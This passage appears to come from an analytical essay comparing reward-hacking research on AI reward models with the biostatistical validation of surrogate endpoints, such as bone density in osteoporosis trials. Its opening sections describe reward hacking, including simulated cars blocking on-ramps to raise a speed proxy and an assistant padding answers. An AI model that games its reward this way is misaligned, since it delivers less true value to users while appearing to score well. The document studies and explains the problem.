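*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a reward model is safe under any amount of optimization. It calls two reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy increases value under one and decreases it under the other. The paper proves that, if all randomized policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way or one of them treats all policies as equal. Suppose a cleaning robot should get one point for each of three rooms it cleans, but its proxy reward omits the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always, although the second policy is much better. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy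 does not remove the problem. However, useful unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily cause harm in practice.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too strict and judge a proxy relative to the base policy. They call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the steps the base policy takes. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

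One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, the two are clearly correlated. When the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation did not hold in this situation, which human drivers almost never create.

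Their main theorem limits the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's steps, of the ratio of each step's new probability to its old one, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the base policy could also take every step the new policy takes. The more closely the rewards are correlated, the further the policy can move before the guaranteed gain disappears.

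Because χ² has no logarithm, it grows much faster than KL divergence when rare answers become common. In the cooking example with a penalty weight of 1, KL divergence is about 14 and χ² is nearly a million. The theorem guarantees true gains of 0.24 for a weight of 4, 0.11 for a weight of 2 and −19.9 for a weight of 1, almost exactly the gains in the table.

However, these figures require the exact correlation of 0.9992. A developer whose sample missed the dangerous answer would measure a correlation of 1. The subtracted term would then be zero, and the formula would appear to guarantee a true gain of 19.9 when the policy actually loses 19.9. The theorem is correct, but applying it replaces the problem of finding rare errors with the problem of estimating a correlation precisely enough to reflect them.

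Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² penalties in five environments. In all of them, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the language-model test, a large reward model served as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.4 under the large model, and unpenalized training reduced this to 9.2. With a KL penalty the score was 16.8, and with a χ² penalty it was 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs.

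What the penalty measured mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, so that each action looked normal, and over time drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties that compared only the choice of action in each situation failed to improve on the base policy's score of about −73,000. A χ² penalty that also compared which situations the policy reached raised the score to about −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training on the true reward.

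These results use the penalty weight that worked best in each case, and choosing it required the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions alone cannot, in general, provide a bound like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because each action affects the situations that follow.

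Even the better penalty can guarantee only that training will not make the policy worse than the base policy, since staying at the base policy is always an option. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later adopted the same threshold, proving that, under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for its corrected reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

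### A guarantee is different from a prediction

A worst-case theorem has to hold for every pair of rewards with a given distance or correlation, including pairs an adversary might construct. A prediction concerns the reward models that developers train, and it can be accurate even if a few exceptions would be disastrous.

The guarantee can be much weaker than the actual result, as best-of-sixteen sampling shows. Suppose the reward model's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7 with the true reward. Picking the best of sixteen drafts raises the proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and χ² is about 7.3. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem then allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.23 standard deviations. But if the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal, the true reward rises by 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24 standard deviations. The theorem can't guarantee any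 improvement from the correlation alone, because a correlation of 0.7 is also compatible with a reward model whose errors are concentrated among its highest-scoring answers.

EPIC's bound can also guarantee nothing about regret where the distance itself correlates with regret. Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between EPIC distance and regret in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For environments of that size, the bound may require a distance below 0.00003 to guarantee anything. The theorems could not have predicted this correlation, because it depends on which environments and reward functions the researchers generated. For the same reason, it may not hold for reward models that developers build in other ways. Whether a distance predicts regret among those models is a question about trial-level association.

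## What does biostatistics require before a surrogate is trusted?

Measuring trial-level association requires data from more than one trial. The first formal criteria for surrogates, from 1989, used only a single trial. Because of those criteria's shortcomings, medical statisticians now ask for evidence from multiple trials.

### Prentice's four conditions

The statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether a treatment has any effect is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, express this with two equations. Let Z be 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for the others:

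S = μ_S + αZ + error

T = μ_T + βZ + error

Here S is the surrogate, T is the true endpoint, and α and β are the treatment's average effects on S and T. Prentice's definition requires α and β to be both zero or both nonzero. For example, if bone density is the surrogate for fracture risk, a drug that changes one must also change the other.

A single trial yields one α and one β, which is too little to establish a rule like this. Prentice therefore derived four conditions that researchers can check within one trial. They need two more equations:

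T = μ + θS + error

T = μ′ + β_S Z + θ_Z S + error

The slope θ measures how strongly the surrogate predicts the outcome, ignoring treatment. In the last equation, β_S is the part of the treatment effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate value.

| Condition | In an osteoporosis trial | For an agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| α ≠ 0 | The drug changes bone density | Two reward models have different scores |
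| β ≠ 0 | The drug changes the risk of fractures | Policies trained on them earn different true rewards |
| θ ≠ 0 | Patients with denser bones have fewer fractures | Reward models with higher scores produce better policies |
| β_S = 0 | Among patients with equally dense bones, the drug makes no difference | Reward models with equal scores produce equally good policies |

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If a drug prevents fractures only by making bones denser, then once we know a patient's bone density, learning that she took the drug doesn't help us predict her fracture risk. Pairwise accuracy violates this condition in the cooking example, where two reward models with the same accuracy incurred regret on different questions.

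Few real surrogates meet the fourth condition, because most drugs do more than one thing to the body. Even when a drug has only one effect, measurement error is enough to violate the condition. Suppose a drug works entirely through bone density, but 20% of the variation in scan results among patients on the same treatment is error. Adjusting for the scan then removes only 80% of the treatment effect, and the remaining 20% looks like a second pathway. Molenberghs and colleagues note that Prentice himself, among others, considered the conditions too strict for real situations.

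A statistically insignificant β_S also does not prove that β_S is zero. Suppose the total effect β is 2 and the remaining effect β_S is 1, with a standard error of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for β_S runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, which includes both 0, where the surrogate would capture the whole effect, and 2, where it would capture none. A smaller trial would have a wider interval, so the surrogate would pass the test more easily. Similarly, a developer who compared only a few reward models would probably find no significant difference between those with equal scores, even if the score was a poor surrogate.

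The first two conditions have the opposite defect, because even a good surrogate can fail them in a small trial. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) describes a trial in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, which used vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at a year. The two groups differed by 2.8 points at six months and 4.1 points at a year, but neither difference was statistically significant. The surrogate therefore failed both conditions, although patients who saw better at six months clearly tended to see better at a year.

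### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed replacing the test of the fourth condition with an estimate, the *proportion explained*:

PE = (β − β_S) / β

In the macular degeneration trial, β was 4.12 and β_S about 1.43, so the surrogate explained 65% of the treatment effect. Suppose that switching to a new type of reward model improves policies by 10 points of true reward, but by only 4 points when the old and new models have equal agreement scores. The agreement score then explains 60% of the improvement.

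Despite its name, PE is not a proportion, because it can exceed 100%. If the total effect is 2 and the adjusted effect is −1, PE is (2 + 1)/2, or 150%. This can easily happen. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 3 points, and among patients on the same treatment, each extra point on the surrogate goes with one extra point on the outcome. We would then expect the outcome to improve by 3 points, but it improves by only 2, perhaps because a side effect lowers it by 1. Treated patients therefore do 1 point worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value, so the adjusted effect is −1. A PE of 150% means that the surrogate exaggerates the benefit.

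Molenberghs reports a PE of 134% in data on advanced ovarian cancer, where the surrogate was the time until the disease progressed or the patient died, and the true endpoint was survival. In advanced colorectal cancer, the estimate was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval from −497% to 599%. The colorectal treatment had almost no detectable effect on survival, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. A developer who compared two types of reward model that produced almost equally good policies would also be dividing by a number close to zero.

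Buyse and Molenberghs suggested in 1998 that researchers report two simpler quantities. The *relative effect* is β/α, the change in the outcome per unit change in the surrogate. The *adjusted association* is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. PE mixes the two, since it equals the adjusted association times the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the surrogate's, divided by the relative effect.

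A single trial can estimate the adjusted association much more precisely than the relative effect. In the macular degeneration trial, the adjusted association was 0.75, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.82, while the relative effect was 1.45, with an interval from −0.48 to 3.39. The precision differs because every patient adds information about the association, while the trial provides only one pair of effects. Molenberghs compares using the relative effect to predict another drug's benefit to drawing a regression line through the origin and a single point.

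For an agreement score, the relative effect would be the true reward gained per point of agreement, estimated from one pair of reward models. A second pair might give a completely different figure. The adjusted association corresponds most closely to the correlation between proxy reward and true reward across outputs. Developers can measure that correlation precisely and still not know whether the relative effect is stable across pairs.

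### Two kinds of R²

To find out whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome, one needs many pairs of effects. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues published a method for combining trials that became the basis of most later work. In its simplest form it has two stages. First, researchers estimate the treatment's effects separately in each trial i:

S = μ_Si + α_i Z + error_S

T = μ_Ti + β_i Z + error_T

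Then they treat each trial as one data point and fit a line through the pairs of effects:

β_i = λ₀ + λ₁α_i + error

Each stage produces an R², a squared correlation between 0 and 1. The *individual-level R²*, from the first stage, is the squared correlation between the two error terms. It measures how well a patient's surrogate predicts her outcome, given her trial and treatment. The *trial-level R²*, from the second stage, measures how well α_i predicts β_i. A fuller version of the model also uses the surrogate's average in the control group, μ_Si, as a predictor.

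Schultzberg's proof that patient-level and trial-level properties are independent has a simple numerical counterpart. Imagine two families of drugs, each with four trials. Every treatment group has three patients, and the table shows how far each of them is above or below the group's average:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' surrogate values | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| The same patients' outcomes | −1, 0, +1 | +1, −2, +1 |
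| **Individual-level R²** | **1** | **0** |
| Effects on the surrogate in four trials | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Effects on the outcome in the same trials | 3, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| **Trial-level R²** | **0** | **1** |

In Family A, a doctor who knows how a patient's group did on average can predict that patient's outcome perfectly from the surrogate. But the surrogate is useless for comparing drugs. The first drug raises it by 1 point and improves patients' outcomes by 3 points, while the second raises it by 2 points and does nothing for patients. In Family B, the surrogate predicts the benefit of each drug exactly but doesn't help predict which patients will do better than others. Something like Family B can arise when individual measurements are very noisy, because the noise averages out over a large group.

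A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug and a developer choosing a reward model would both want the surrogate in Family B. Family A corresponds to reward models whose scores track true reward closely across an existing set of outputs, but whose agreement scores don't predict which of them will train the best policy. The trial-level R² for an agreement score is the share of the variation in policy quality across reward models that the score explains.

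In real data the two R² values are often closer together. For the ovarian cancer data, Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.94 and an individual-level R² of 0.89. The surrogate is excellent by this standard, even though its proportion explained was 134%, and a true proportion can't exceed 100%. In colorectal cancer both R² values were 0.57.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a trial. The macular degeneration patients came from 36 medical centers, and treating each center as a small trial gave a trial-level R² of 0.69. Molenberghs and colleagues analyzed five schizophrenia trials twice, first treating each trial as a unit and then each of the 176 investigators, some of whom had treated only two patients. The R² was consistently higher with the five trials as units, and they warn that a regression on so few points may be too optimistic. With reward models, training several policies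 on each one helps to estimate its data point more precisely but doesn't add new points, because those policies all share the same agreement score.

### Correcting for estimation error

Researchers never observe the true effects α_i and β_i, only estimates from a limited number of patients. Errors in these estimates can hide a strong relationship or create a false one. Suppose estimation error varies across trials as much as the true effects do. If the true effects have a correlation of 0.9 and the errors are independent, the estimates will have a correlation of 0.45, which gives an R² of 0.2. If the true effects are unrelated but the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimates will also have a correlation of 0.45.

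The errors in the two estimates are often related because both estimates come from the same patients. If the treatment group happens to include healthier people, both the surrogate and the outcome will look better. ISPOR therefore considers it unsuitable to simply regress one set of estimates on the other. It also criticizes the usual remedy, which gives more weight to trials with precise outcome estimates, because this ignores error in the surrogate estimates and the link between the two errors. It recommends models that estimate both effects together, so that researchers can separate variation in the true effects from variation due to error.

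An agreement score based on thousands of comparisons has little error. The larger uncertainty is probably in the policy's true reward, since training twice on the same reward model can give different results. Developers would need repeated runs to measure this variation. They would also need different prompts for calculating the agreement score and evaluating the policy, or the two errors could be correlated.

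### Predicting the next trial

A high R² shows that a model fits completed trials. ISPOR recommends also checking its predictions by *cross-validation*, in which researchers fit the model to some of the trials and predict the results of the others. The simplest version leaves out one trial at a time. In Family A, a model fitted to the first, third and fourth trials predicts a benefit of 2.9 points for the second drug, which had no benefit. The equivalent for an agreement score is to fit the relationship without one reward model, use that reward model's score to predict how good its policy will be, and then train the policy to check the prediction.

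The prediction for a new trial is uncertain for three reasons. Its own estimate of the effect on the surrogate contains error, and so does the line fitted to earlier trials. The third source is the part of the outcome that the surrogate does not predict, whose variance is

(1 − trial-level R²) × variance of β_i

More data can shrink the first two sources of error but not the third. The standard deviation of the prediction error is at least 50% of the standard deviation of the effects when the trial-level R² is 0.75, and at least 71% when it is 0.5. So once the first source of error is small, measuring a reward model's agreement on a million more outputs would not help.

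The *surrogate threshold effect*, which Burzykowski and Buyse proposed in 2006, is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero. Suppose that each point gained on the surrogate predicts one point of benefit, and that true benefits have a standard deviation of 2 points across trials. If R² is 0.75, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the interval extends 1.96 points on either side of the prediction. A drug must raise the surrogate by at least 1.96 points for us to be confident that it helps. If R² is 0.96, the threshold falls to 0.78 points.

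These figures assume that researchers know the line exactly. With few earlier trials the threshold is higher, and it can be impractically high even if the estimated R² is close to 1. Molenberghs and colleagues advise that the threshold should lie well within the range of effects that earlier trials have produced, because a surrogate is not much use if no drug has ever moved it past the threshold.

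For an agreement score, the threshold would be the smallest difference in score between two reward models that reliably predicts which one will produce the better policy. If the threshold were 4 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, a developer choosing between reward models with accuracies of 70% and 72% could not rely on the difference. A threshold would be more useful to that developer than a correlation, because it applies directly to the choice between the two models.

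### What official bodies ask for

ISPOR's 2026 report is advice for the agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a treatment. It sorts evidence for a surrogate into three levels:

- Level 3 is biological plausibility, a reason to expect that changing the surrogate will change the outcome.
- Level 2 is individual-level association.
- Level 1 is trial-level association across several randomized trials.

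ISPOR considers plausibility necessary but not sufficient, and treats Level 1 as arguably the most important because it allows an agency to predict a treatment's benefit. Ideally, the correlations at both statistical levels and the lower ends of their confidence intervals should be close to 1. ISPOR also advises against assuming that a relationship found with one kind of treatment or patient will hold for another.

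A regret theorem for reward models is closest to Level 3, because it gives a reason to expect, under certain assumptions, that better agreement will lead to better behavior. Output-by-output agreement between a reward model and the true reward is Level 2. Only results from policies trained on many reward models would count as Level 1.

Agencies do not agree on how strong the association must be. According to ISPOR, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is the only agency that sets a numerical minimum, which applies to the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. Under the cut-offs usually cited from IQWiG's 2011 report on cancer surrogates, a surrogate is valid if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85 and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.7. Otherwise, its validity is unclear. These cut-offs are correlations between treatment effects,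 so the corresponding R² values are 0.72 and 0.49.

Guidance for Britain's agency, NICE, suggests that a minimum correlation may be unnecessary and that agencies should instead look at the predictions and their uncertainty. This seems the better approach for a developer, who needs to know how much worse a particular choice might make the results. But a minimum for the lower end of the correlation's interval does prevent anyone from declaring a surrogate valid on the basis of a high correlation from five or six trials.

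Agencies rarely see evidence of this quality. ISPOR found that few appraisals of new treatments used Level 1 evidence in their economic models, mainly because it requires complete outcome data from many similar trials.

### A surrogate that passed: bone density

Even a familiar measurement can need a lot of evidence before it is trusted as a surrogate. Doctors have routinely used bone mineral density since the 1980s, and it has long been the standard way to diagnose osteoporosis. But to show that a new treatment prevents fractures, a drug company typically had to enroll 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years or more. IFP estimates that each trial cost more than $500 million.

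In 2013, academics started the SABRE project (Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint). Nearly all osteoporosis trials had already recorded both bone density and fractures, so the researchers could use existing data instead of running new trials. But they needed each patient's data, which belonged to many companies. Some datasets had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals, and the researchers had to track them down and negotiate for each one. The project eventually collected 52 randomized trials with 160,000 patients from about 15 companies, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's announcement, *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025). The project took 12 years and cost around $2 million.

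Not all of these trials were suitable for every analysis. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial they calculated how much more hip bone density had increased with the drug than with the placebo, and how much the drug had reduced the risk of fractures. These were the results for bone density after 24 months:

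| Type of fracture | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 14 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 14 | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Other than spine | 15 | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| All | 15 | 0.66 (0.25–0.80) | 1.83% |

The intervals are wide because the precision of a trial-level R² depends on the number of trials. The figure for spine fractures comes from 70,447 participants but only 14 data points. To get that many data points, a developer would have to train policies on 14 different reward models, and still could not tell a strong relationship from a fairly weak one.

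Bone density after 12 months was a weaker surrogate, with an R² of 0.59 for spine fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures. Even at 24 months, bone density is least reliable as a surrogate for hip fractures, which are among the most dangerous. IFP reports that about a quarter of patients die within a year of a hip fracture.

SABRE's analysis weighted trials by the precision of their fracture results, a method ISPOR considers adequate only for rough exploration. This is probably a minor problem because large trials measure average changes in bone density quite precisely, and random variation in the number of fractures is more likely to have lowered the R² than raised it.

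The threshold effects apply to the difference between drug and placebo. If a drug raises hip bone density by 2% more than a placebo, we can expect it to prevent some spine fractures, but we can't be confident that it prevents hip fractures. About half the drugs in the trials fell short of the threshold for hip fractures, and all but one exceeded the threshold for spine fractures. *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density* (Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2022) also gives thresholds for larger benefits. An increase of 3.0% over placebo is needed to predict that a drug will reduce spine fractures by at least 30%, and an increase of 4.6% to predict a reduction of at least 50%.

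Eastell and colleagues then checked how often a drug that exceeded a threshold had significantly reduced fractures. Counting each type of fracture in each trial as one case, this held in 27 of 28 cases from the trials used to set the thresholds. The rule was also right in 10 of 11 cases from other trials, which were a more informative test. The exception was sodium fluoride, which increased both bone density and fractures.

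This record is good, but the check was somewhat lenient. Eastell and colleagues left out cases with too few fractures for a reliable test, and they used each trial's reported effect size to decide how many were enough. Small effects take more fractures to detect, so this rule tends to exclude drugs that did little. Anyone checking an agreement score would be similarly tempted to discard training runs with unclear results.

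In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later tested how small a trial could be. They repeatedly drew random groups of patients from existing trials and compared each group's average change in bone density with the threshold. For 9 of the 11 trials with data on spine fractures, at least 90% of the simulated trials with more than about 500 patients agreed with the original fracture results.

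On December 19, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) accepted the 24-month percentage change in total hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint for late-stage trials of new drugs in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It is the first surrogate endpoint to complete the agency's formal qualification program, which Congress established in 2016. IFP cites estimates that trials will need only 500 to 1,000 patients and could cost less than $100 million. The savings in time may be smaller, since the FDA estimates that fracture trials take two to five years and the new measure takes two.

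Bone density earned this status without meeting some of the stricter standards. By the cut-offs usually attributed to IQWiG, its validity would be unclear for every type of fracture, because even the highest lower limit, an R² of 0.33, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.57. It also does not satisfy Prentice's fourth condition, because *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (2020), an earlier SABRE analysis of 23 trials, found that changes in hip density explained only 44% to 67% of the reduction in fractures. An agreement score could likewise be useful without explaining everything about a policy's behavior, if it predicted results reliably across reward models.

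The FDA's decision is also narrow. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, points out that the decision concerns average differences between groups of patients. It does not establish that the change in one patient's bone density predicts whether she will break a bone, and it does not let bone density replace evidence on safety.

Kawaguchi adds that a drug with a new mechanism may need further evidence. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, found similar results whether they included all drugs or only those that slow bone breakdown. For spine fractures, the R² at 24 months was 0.73 with all drugs and 0.78 with the narrower group. However, only two of the 14 trials in the all-drug analysis tested other kinds of drugs, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal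 a mechanism for which the relationship does not hold.

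## How can a treatment improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome?

Sodium fluoride increases bone density, and people with denser bones generally have fewer fractures, but patients who took the drug had more fractures. Chen, Geng and Jia named this pattern the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). In the paradox, a treatment worsens the outcome even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate is good for the outcome.

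The paradox can occur even in a well-run randomized trial. Chen and colleagues point out that you can know that a treatment improves the surrogate, and that improving the surrogate improves the outcome, and still not know whether the treatment helps or harms.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three causes of this paradox. The treatment may affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. A common cause may make the surrogate and the outcome rise and fall together. Or the treatment may raise the surrogate mainly in people for whom a higher value is harmful.

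All three causes can arise in reward modeling if we treat training as the treatment, prompts as the patients and the proxy reward as the surrogate. Training doesn't change the agreement score, so the score can't be the surrogate. It is the developer's evidence that a higher proxy reward goes with a higher true reward, and the paradox here is that training can lower the true reward even though that evidence is correct. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has the same form, since it requires a proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. But the statisticians who studied the paradox wrote about medicine, so applying their three causes to a cooking assistant is an extrapolation.

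### A path around the surrogate

Imagine a trial with equal numbers of frail and fit patients, where higher numbers are better:

| Patients | Surrogate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frail, no drug | 0 | 0 |
| Fit, no drug | 10 | 10 |
| Frail, drug | 2 | −2 |
| Fit, drug | 12 | 8 |

The drug raises the surrogate by 2 points and lowers the outcome by 2. Yet the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly among treated patients and among untreated patients.

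One explanation is that each point of the surrogate adds a point to the outcome, but the drug also has a side effect that lowers the outcome by 4 points. The net effect is 2 − 4 = −2. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives warfarin as a real example. Warfarin prevents strokes, which helps people live longer, but it can also cause major bleeding, which may kill them. A study that used strokes as a surrogate for survival would miss the deaths from bleeding.

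For a reward model, the equivalent is a feature that the proxy reward doesn't measure. Suppose the cooking assistant's reward model receives each answer but not the profile where cooks list their allergies. Training leads the assistant to suggest richer and more varied recipes, which score higher and which most cooks enjoy, and also to put nuts in more of them. The nuts don't affect the score, but they are dangerous to some cooks, and this harm could outweigh the benefit of the better recipes.

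### A common cause

The same table could also arise if the drug has no side effects and the surrogate itself is harmful, with each point lowering the outcome by one point. In this case, being fit adds 10 points to the surrogate and directly adds 20 to the outcome. Fit patients without the drug then have an outcome of 20 − 10 = 10, as in the table, and the other three rows match too. The surrogate looks beneficial because fitness raises both the surrogate and the outcome.

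Randomization does not prevent this error. It makes the drug and control groups equally fit on average, but it does not assign patients their surrogate values, so patients with different values may still differ in fitness.

The trial therefore can't tell us whether to blame the drug or the surrogate, and the answer matters for the next drug. If a new drug raises the surrogate by 2 points and has no side effects, it will improve the outcome by 2 points under the first explanation and worsen it by 2 under the second. (By Chen and colleagues' definition, only the first explanation is a surrogate paradox, because they require the surrogate to have a beneficial effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* requires only a positive association, which includes both.)

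Length can mislead a reward model in this way. Suppose people wrote all the answers in its training data. Novice cooks wrote answers of about 100 words, worth 4 points each. Experts had more to say, so their answers were about 300 words long and worth 8 points each. The writer's knowledge causes both the length and the quality of an answer. A reward model that looks only at length and prefers longer answers would rank every expert's answer above every novice's, so its pairwise accuracy on those pairs would be 100%.

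Training can make the assistant's answers longer without giving it an expert's knowledge. If every 100 words of padding lowers an answer's value by 1 point, padding an answer from 100 words to 300 lowers its value by 2 points, whereas the pattern in the human-written data would predict a gain of 4.

### Gains in the wrong places

The paradox can occur even if the treatment works only through the surrogate and no common cause distorts the evidence. All it takes is for the surrogate to have different effects on different people:

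| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 60% | 40% | |
| Effect of one unit of surrogate on the outcome | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Effect of the treatment on the surrogate | +0.1 | +1 | +0.46 |
| Effect of the treatment on the outcome | +0.1 | −1 | −0.34 |

The treatment raises the surrogate on average, and a higher surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment raises the surrogate most in people for whom a higher surrogate is harmful. Its average effect on the outcome is the product of the two average effects plus their covariance, which measures whether the two effects tend to be large in the same people. The product is 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.092 and the covariance is −0.432, so the average effect on the outcome is 0.092 − 0.432 = −0.34.

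The average effect on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on the outcome. A treatment that raised the surrogate by 0.46 in everyone would improve the average outcome by 0.092. A treatment that raised it by 0.77 in Group 1 and didn't change it in Group 2 would have the same average effect on the surrogate but improve the average outcome by 0.46.

The cooking assistant could have the same problem if its reward model favors detail. On 60% of prompts, cooks want a full recipe, and more detail helps them. On the other 40%, cooks at the stove have a quick question, and more detail gets in the way. Training adds only 0.1 units of detail to the recipes, which are already thorough, but 1 unit to the quick answers. The proxy reward rises by 0.46, while the true reward falls by 0.34 because the 0.06 gain from recipes is smaller than the 0.40 loss from quick answers.

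If the answers differ only in detail, this reward model orders every pair correctly on recipe prompts and every pair wrongly on quick questions, so its pairwise accuracy is 60%. If training still added 0.1 units of detail where detail helps and 1 unit where it hurts, the true reward would rise only if the accuracy were above 91%. If training added the same amount of detail everywhere, an accuracy above 50% would be enough.

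### Sorting patients by what would have happened

Prentice's fourth condition compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected that these may be different kinds of patients, because the treatment affects who ends up with that value. They proposed *principal stratification*, which groups patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have with and without the treatment. The treatment can't change this pair, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair.

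Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, apply the idea to colon cancer. Their surrogate is whether a patient is free of disease after three years, and the true endpoint is survival to five years. With invented numbers, the groups might look like this:

| Type of patient | Share | Survive without treatment | Survive with treatment |
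|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free either way | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Disease-free only with treatment | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Cancer returns either way | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The treatment raises survival from 62% to 70% and doesn't lower it for any type of patient. But among patients who are disease-free at three years, 87% of the treated survive, compared with 90% of the untreated. Among patients whose cancer has returned, 30% of the treated survive, compared with 34% of the untreated. The treatment looks harmful at both values of the surrogate because it moves the middle type from the group whose cancer has returned to the disease-free group. These patients survive less often than those who stay disease-free with or without treatment, and more often than those whose cancer returns either way, so moving them lowers the treated patients' average survival in both groups.

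Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, require a good surrogate to have two properties:

- *Causal necessity*: if the treatment does not change the surrogate for a group of patients, it has no average effect on their outcomes.
- *Causal sufficiency*: if the treatment changes the surrogate by more than some fixed amount, it does have an average effect on outcomes.

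The colon cancer example has both properties, although it violates Prentice's fourth condition. To show how strongly the surrogate predicts the benefit, Gilbert and Hudgens define the *causal effect predictiveness surface*:

CEP(s₁, s₀) = risk with treatment − risk without treatment

Both risks are for patients whose surrogate would be s₁ with the treatment and s₀ without it. Causal necessity means that the surface is zero wherever s₁ = s₀. In the example, it is zero for the first and last types of patient. It is −40 percentage points for the middle type, whose risk of death falls from 60% to 20%. For a surrogate with many levels, the surface should be further from zero where the gap between s₁ and s₀ is larger.

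These properties do not rule out the surrogate paradox. Causal sufficiency requires an effect on the outcome in either direction, so the treatment that raised the surrogate by 0.46 and lowered the outcome by 0.34 has both properties. Gilbert and Hudgens also suggest a one-sided version for placebo-controlled trials that requires large gains on the surrogate to reduce the risk. The same treatment fails this version if a gain of one unit counts as large.

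A more practical difficulty is that each patient either receives the treatment or does not, so researchers never observe both surrogate values. The problem is smaller in HIV vaccine trials, where the surrogate is an immune response to the virus. Almost nobody has this response after a placebo, so s₀ is known, but researchers still don't know how strongly placebo recipients would have responded to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens predict this from a measurement made before vaccination, assuming that the measurement doesn't help predict infection risk once the immune response is known. Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest* that, in general, trial data alone often can't determine the effects within these groups.

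Jiang and colleagues use several trials instead. Suppose at first that the treatment never causes a recurrence, an assumption called *monotonicity*. The shares of the three types then follow from how many patients are disease-free in each arm. Let a and b be the five-year survival rates, with treatment, of patients who stay disease-free either way and of those who do so only because of the treatment. In the example, 61 of every 100 treated patients are disease-free at three years and alive at five. If a second trial has 30% of the first type and 40% of the middle type, the number is 59:

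50a + 20b = 61

30a + 40b = 59

The solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, as in the table. A similar pair of equations gives the survival rates without treatment. Without monotonicity, the method needs at least three trials.

This works only if patients of the same type have the same survival rates in every trial, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge may not be directly testable. Their data from ten colon cancer trials contradicted monotonicity, but they concluded that three-year disease-free survival had both causal properties as a surrogate for five-year survival.

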